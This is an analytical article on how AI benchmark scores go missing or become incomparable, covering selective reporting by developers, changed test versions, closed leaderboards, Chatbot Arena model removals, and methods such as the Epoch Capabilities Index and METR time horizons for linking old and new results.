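OpenAI gave its reasons for dropping the two SWE-bench tests in separate articles. Saturation is a likely reason for dropping the first four tests in the table, because GPT-5 had scored above 93% on them. It is a weaker explanation for MultiChallenge and the airline test, where GPT-5 scored at least 30 points below the maximum, although later models may have closed that gap before September 2026.

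OpenAI also wrote the two pages for different purposes, the first for programmers who build products with its models and the second to introduce a new model to everyone. The missing rows therefore don't show that OpenAI stopped running these tests or that it published no later scores elsewhere.

Some tests changed form before developers stopped reporting them. AINews' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work* gives a GDPval score of 70.9% for that model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported an Elo rating of 1,747.8 from Artificial Analysis's version of the test, and for GPT-6 Astra it reported neither. The percentage and the Elo rating can't be compared without running one of the models on both versions.

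Readers can't always fill gaps in a new announcement with scores from older ones. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation that scores from outside its current table are generally not directly comparable, because graders, datasets and other details change. For example, the MultiChallenge scores on its GPT-5 page came from a different grading model, which OpenAI adopted after finding that the default one often made mistakes. The page's scores on Humanity's Last Exam also differed slightly from those in an earlier OpenAI post, which came from an older version of the exam.

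### How selective reporting changes an average

Suppose a new model's scores on five tests change by +20, +12, +5, 0 and −3 points. The average gain is 6.8 points. If the developer publishes only the best three results, the average published gain is 12.3 points, although every published number is correct.

Publishing only the best results can make a model look better than an equally good rival. Suppose two equally good models take five tests, and the gap between their scores on each test has a standard error of 2.5 points, about right for two separate scores near 80% on 500 questions. Some gaps will favour the new model by chance. If its developer publishes only the three most favourable, their average lead will be about 1.4 points.

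In the first example, leaving out two results also hides the 3-point decline. OpenAI published such a decline in August 2025, when it reported that GPT-5 scored 62.6% on the airline test and its older model o3 scored 64.8%. The 2.2-point gap could easily be chance, since it would be within the margin of error even on a test with 500 tasks. The GPT-6 Astra page has no airline score, so readers can't tell from it whether the newer model did better or worse.

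Replacing a test can distort a chart in the opposite direction. In this invented example, a developer tracks the average of four tests and replaces the easiest with a much harder one:

| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 75% |
| C | 65% | 70% |
| D | 60% | 65% |
| E, which replaces A | Not run | 30% |

Suppose the average score on tests A to D rises from 70% for an old model to 75% for a new one. If the developer replaces A with a harder test, E, for the new model only, the new average is 60%. The chart then shows a 10-point fall, although the new model did better on every test both models took. Replacing a hard test with an easy one would exaggerate progress instead.

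Terminal-Bench scores also became hard to compare when the benchmark changed versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on version 2.1 in July 2026, and OpenAI listed it at 37.3% on version 4.0 in September. Plotting both scores as one series would show a drop of more than 50 points for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol also went from leading Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 5.7 points on version 2.1 to trailing it by 7.2 on version 4.0.

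OpenAI published Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes them easy to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, 20.6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI left GPT-5.6 Sol's score blank. GPT-6 Astra scored 32.4 points higher than GPT-5's 24.8% on that benchmark, but the gain combines better models with the addition of tools.

### Innocent and flattering omissions

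A developer may leave out a benchmark score because the test is saturated, faulty, too expensive to run or irrelevant to the new product, in which case it would have left out a good score too. It may also leave out a score because the result is disappointing, when it would have published a better one. Readers can't tell these reasons apart from the missing score alone, and both may apply at once, as with SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found many faulty tasks but also trailed Anthropic.

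OpenAI published some results in which GPT-6 Astra trailed Anthropic's models. The model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the three Anthropic models in the same table scored between 63.6% and 65.0%. OpenAI also reported that the model trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It may still have left out other unfavourable results.

Agarwal and Jain encountered unreported scores when they compared Indian models with others. They write that "not reported" could mean the developer didn't run the test, ran it but didn't disclose the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered it irrelevant to the model. They don't try to separate these cases, because public information isn't enough to tell them apart.

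Agarwal and Jain looked at seven tests of general ability and three groups of models: leading models, mid-sized models from outside India, and Indian models. Only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam had scores from all three groups, because the leading developers no longer reported the older tests and the Indian developers had not reported the newest ones. Most of the 12 organisations in India's public programme for AI models had no published results in the areas the study covered. Agarwal and Jain warn that this doesn't mean those organisations' models are weak.

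A developer could remove much of the doubt about missing scores by listing its tests before seeing the results, or by marking each missing score as "not run" or "not published". Independent testers can fill some gaps while a model is still available. Researchers can also use a statistical test to look for strategic reporting, but they can't infer the motive from a single missing score.

### The decline in reporting on bias and environmental costs

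*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on several years of evidence from 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 later sources. It covers seven topics, including bias, environmental costs, privacy and the working conditions of people who label data.

Reviewers scored each report from 0 to 3 on every topic. A report got 0 if it didn't cover the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to understand them. The criteria for costs were slightly different, because developers report those as hardware or resource use instead of test scores. These yearly averages combine the study's quarterly figures for developers' reports, weighted by the number of models:

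| Release date | Models | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| First nine months of 2025 | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Reporting on environmental impact clearly declined. The decline in reporting on bias was smaller and less steady. In the third quarter of 2025, the average for bias reporting was 1.09, the highest since early 2023, although only 11 models came out in that quarter.

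New developers who had never reported much could account for part of the change, so Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same company. Meta scored 3 for its reporting on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only 0 or 1 for its four later models. It had stopped reporting details that it had shown it could provide.

Environmental reporting declined overall, but Meta did not cut back in the same way. It scored 3 on that topic for six of its seven models, including Llama 4. Google scored 0 for all four Gemini models in the study, but 2, 2 and 1 for Gemma 1, 2 and 3, whose weights anyone can download.

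The researchers interviewed model developers in September 2025 to find out why reporting had declined. One person from a for-profit company said of bias, "it's something we downplay", and mentioned the political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. These are direct accounts of companies omitting information to look better, which outsiders can rarely detect from published scores.

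Other interviewees gave innocent reasons. One said that some kinds of bias depend so much on context that no suitable tests exist. Another said that some cloud providers won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes it hard to estimate the environmental effects of using them. The interviews were anonymous and not meant to be representative, so they can't show how common each reason is.

Later sources were much more detailed than developers' own reports. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.62 across the topics, compared with 0.72 for developers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for outside studies on these topics but included developers' reports whether or not they covered them. Some of the 183 later sources also weren't independent. Outsiders alone produced 152, developers alone produced 13, and developers who tested both their own models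 and other companies' produced 18.

Independent researchers can test a released model for bias, but they need the developer's data to measure how much electricity its training used. If developers stop publishing that data, nobody else can continue the record with the same precision.

### The closure of two public collections

Some scores disappear because people stop collecting them. For its Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face ran open models through a common test harness, so outsiders could compare them without relying on developers' own tests. The leaderboard was at the centre of the 2023 dispute over LLaMA-65B's MMLU score.

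Hugging Face's leaderboard had two versions. The first, from 2023, came to include six tests, among them MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Hugging Face replaced all six in June 2024 because the leading models' scores had bunched together near the top and some models showed signs of contamination. The new set included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR.

The two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard had no test in common, so their averages couldn't form a continuous series, and only models with results on both versions could link them. Hugging Face also rescaled scores in the second version so that random guessing earned 0, which lowered scores on multiple-choice tests. For example, a score of 40% on a four-option test became 20%.

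Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. It said that the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that the ranking could encourage developers to improve models in directions that no longer mattered. These are good reasons to stop ranking new models, but the decision also ended a source of independent results for small open models, which few others test.

In July 2025, Meta closed Papers with Code, a site it owned and the source of Ott and colleagues' data. Copies of the site's data remain available, including tables of results and links between papers and code.

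An archive preserves old scores but doesn't add new ones, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to study how benchmarks age. Under Ott and colleagues' rule for "disbanded" benchmarks, every benchmark in the archive would appear disbanded by 2026, including those still in daily use. The site was revived in 2026, so the record can be extended, but someone still has to collect the results from the months in between.

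### Models removed from Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard can stay open but stop measuring many of the models it lists. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates ratings from these votes, so a model's rating reflects current use only while people keep voting on its answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 public models on Chatbot Arena. The site's published code listed 47 as retired, but the paper found that 205 had stopped or almost stopped appearing in votes without notice to their developers.

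The site's policy allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer models in the same series existed, or if several other companies offered something better at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily check whether the site follows this rule, because the rule doesn't define "same series" or specify which prices count. They also found inactive models that didn't meet the conditions.

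About 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models became inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary models. If open and proprietary models each made up about half of the 243 models, the difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is weak evidence that the site treated open models differently. The lack of notice is a clearer problem.

Removing a model can also change the ratings of those that remain. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and estimates the chance that model i beats model j as

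P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

This formula assumes that each model's strength stays the same and that a chain of votes connects all the models. If A often beats B and B often beats C, the formula can estimate how often A would beat C, even if voters have never compared the two.

The assumption that a model's strength stays constant fails if users start asking for different things. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. Over equal numbers of both, B wins 55% of the votes. If the site removes D before the second kind becomes common, B's record against D stays close to 90%, and B looks much stronger than it is. In the full simulation of four models, removing D halfway through completely changed their final order.

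Requests on the real site did change, with the Russian share growing from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A removed model that was good at Russian could not have benefited from this growth. But the simulation shows only how removal can distort a ranking, not how far the real ratings were wrong, because the simulated models differed sharply between the two tasks and real models may differ much less.

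Old and new models can also become impossible to compare if the site removes the old ones before enough new ones have faced them. Without common opponents to connect the two groups, the formula can't determine how much stronger the new models are, although the ranking within each group may still be sound.

Chatbot Arena allowed some developers to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The count is approximate because they identified private versions partly by asking the models who had made them. If 27 equally good versions had ratings with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

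Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of these models received few votes. They recommend that Chatbot Arena publish a full list of inactive models and prohibit developers from withdrawing scores after a test.

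## Joining old and new benchmarks into one record, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot Arena can compare an old model with a new one only if a chain of votes connects them, and benchmark scores need a similar chain. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, but the leading developers of 2026 no longer publish MMLU scores, and GPT-3 would do little better than guessing on the tests they do report. Giving both models the same test might not help much either, because every leading model of 2026 scores near the maximum on a test easy enough to measure GPT-3. To compare the two, researchers have to link them through models and tests from the years in between.

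### Linking two models that share no test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

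In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not run |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | Not run | 73% |

The scale has no natural zero, so we can set Test 1's difficulty to 0. The old model scored 50% on it and therefore has an ability of 0. Under the formula, the middle model's 88% on Test 1 puts its ability 2 units above the test's difficulty, at 2. Its 27% on Test 2 puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, which must be 3. The new model's 73% on Test 2 puts it 1 unit above, at 4. It is therefore 4 units ahead of the old model, although they share no test. The formula also gives estimates of the missing scores: about 5% for the old model on Test 2 and 98% for the new one on Test 1.

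The result depends on the slopes. If Test 2 had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the new model at 3. Two scores can't determine a slope, so a real analysis needs many models on each test. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

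### Why scores near 0% or 100% carry little information

On Test 1, a model that improves from 50% to 51% gains 0.04 units of ability, while one that improves from 98% to 99% gains 0.70. On a 500-question test, each improvement is five more correct answers. A few errors in the answer key can therefore greatly change the estimated ability of a model that scores near the top, along with the estimates for every model linked through it. Ho and colleagues also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them.

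The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To reduce the problem of extreme scores, the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after rescaling, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a machine learning test, have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. Epoch AI published the expected scores in the first two rows, and the last two follow from its formula:

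| Model's index value | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models well around 145 on the combined scale, but its scores hardly differ between a model at 169 and one at 174. On WeirdML, those two models still score about 4 points apart.

### How errors travel along the chain

Suppose leaked questions raised the middle model's score on Test 1 from 80% to 88%. Its true ability would be 1.4 instead of 2, and the new model's would be 3.4 instead of 4. The leak would exaggerate the new model's ability even though nobody ran that model on Test 1. A leak that raised the middle model's score on Test 2 would have the opposite effect, because Test 2 would look easier than it is. Selective reporting also affects the estimates, since the method treats an unpublished bad score as missing.

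Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in benchmarks from 2024 or later. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a score on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others. Models' estimated abilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's main estimate of 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size.

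This is reasonable evidence against general score inflation worth a year of progress, which would be more than four times as large. It doesn't rule out inflation worth a few months of progress, or more for a single developer, because the 0.12 is an average over models. The date limit excluded MMLU and GSM8K, for which there is good evidence that developers' preparation raised scores. Publishing a score is also an imperfect sign of preparation. Practice with a common question format could raise scores on both groups equally, and the comparison would miss it. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, but the code is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

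The overall rate of progress was more stable under other checks. Ho and colleagues dropped random benchmarks 100 times and got a median rate of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale made little difference. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.

### The index's values and trend in late 2026

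In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within a week. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5, from August 2025, is fixed at 150, so Claude Fable 5.2's score is a rise of 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. That is faster than the earlier trend, although a rate based on two models is imprecise.

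Changes in the pace of progress are hard to establish with this method. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tested the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The result is more believable because METR's separate measurements also suggested faster progress in 2024.

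METR later found that Anthropic's progress on the index had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative for its conclusions about risk, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

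The Epoch index has also failed to show a break from trend that appeared in OpenAI's figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. METR's own index, MCI, doesn't show the break either, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

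There is little benchmark data from before 2023. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older scores, the estimated rate fell to 0.42 units a year. They estimated the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0. To many users, the earlier jump seemed larger. They may have been wrong, since several strong models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and made the last step look small, but Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for early models are especially unreliable.

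Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses the same formula as Epoch AI's, but the two sets of scores would be on the same scale only if they shared enough models and tests. According to notes on the company's model documentation, titled *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the internal and public data, so Anthropic's values are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

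### One number for many skills

Two models with the same index value can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of nearly the same data found that two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was general ability and the second was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

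Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which help readers interested in one of those fields. The general index still depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost twice without adding any new questions.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any claim about the size of an improvement. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI capability has such a unit. Lewis argues that scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The straight-line check partly supports this, because two curves that fit the data equally well assign different distances to scores near 0% and 100%. The distances differ less for scores in the middle of a test's range, which is another reason to link models through tests of suitable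 difficulty. But even a perfectly linked scale could not establish that 10 index points in 2024 and 10 in 2026 represent the same gain in useful ability.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to do them, a unit that has meaning outside the tests. Its tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

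METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than inferring it from other models' scores, so old and new sets of tasks should in principle give the same horizon. METR (2026) could check this in January 2026, when it enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, some of which had been confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

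The last column of this table comes from a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to convert their ability estimates into horizons:

| Model | Old tasks, minutes | New tasks, minutes | Change | Converted from ability, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 43 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 108 |
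| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 181 |

Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were wide. But the estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, so progress looked faster. For models since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR extended the trend back to 2019 by joining its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones. The joined series had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old series. This agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because both series use the same values for the three earliest models, and the earliest points strongly affect the slope of a long trend line.

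The estimates changed again in March 2026, when METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Fitting other reasonable curves would have lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. By May the tasks were almost too easy for the models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

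Outside analysts have found the trend more dependable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

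The time horizon and the Rosetta Stone scale broadly agree. Ability estimated on the scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Converting ability into a horizon can still be far off for individual models. Claude Opus 4's measured horizon was at least twice its converted one. Strength in coding would help to explain the gap, since METR's tasks are mostly technical.

Conversions are even riskier when people apply them to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation and some from differences in the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success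 criteria, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Re-running old models before they disappear

The cleanest way to join two benchmarks is to run the same models on both in the same harness. SPEC gets this kind of overlap for processors by requiring scores on both the old and new suites during a changeover. This is harder for AI models because their developers withdraw them. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its old series. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had been too weak at release to affect the trend. Before GPT-4 and o1-preview were withdrawn, METR had run them on the new tasks, but only in its old harness.

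METR changed its harness and its tasks at the same time, so it ran several models in both the old and new harnesses to separate the two effects. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 in the new harness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, each of the three models it tested had almost the same horizon in both harnesses. METR concluded that the harness accounted for a relatively small share of the change.

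Such checks take METR at least one to two weeks. It usually runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among other models.

Most of the historical results in the Epoch index were produced by other people. Epoch AI had run only five of the benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone data itself, with consistent set-ups. For the rest, the harness could differ from model to model, and Ho and colleagues used the highest result when a model had several. Epoch AI lists better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons among its next steps. It gives priority to frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is less complete.

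### Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever

If nobody can re-run a model, researchers depend on records of earlier tests. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public repository for these records, with tools that convert results from several common evaluation harnesses. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines the records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Its collection contains 101,843 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. That is fewer than 3% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, even if no pair has more than one result.

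Much of the work is matching results that belong together. One source may call a model "gpt-4" and another "gpt-4-0613", and a score labelled "MATH" may come from the 500-problem subset. Evaluation Cards maps these names to common identifiers and records the exact benchmark, subset and metric behind each score. It also has an optional field for whether a benchmark or model is maintained, deprecated or superseded.

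Reuel and colleagues found large gaps in the records:

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Results, grouped by model, benchmark and metric, that lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

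The missing details include the prompt and the settings for generating answers. Where both a developer and an outside tester reported a result, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers filled in none. The documentation figure measures completeness against the researchers' own demanding list, so a low value doesn't mean a benchmark is unsound.

The last two rows matter most for a linked record. When only one party has reported a score, nobody can tell whether an unusual harness produced it. Where several organisations reported, their results often disagreed. However, these cases are a small and probably unrepresentative part of the collection, because well-known models and tests attract more testers. Statistical linking can average out some of these differences if a model has many scores. It can't correct a difference that affects most of the scores from one period,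 such as a general change in harnesses, unless someone has run the same models under both conditions.
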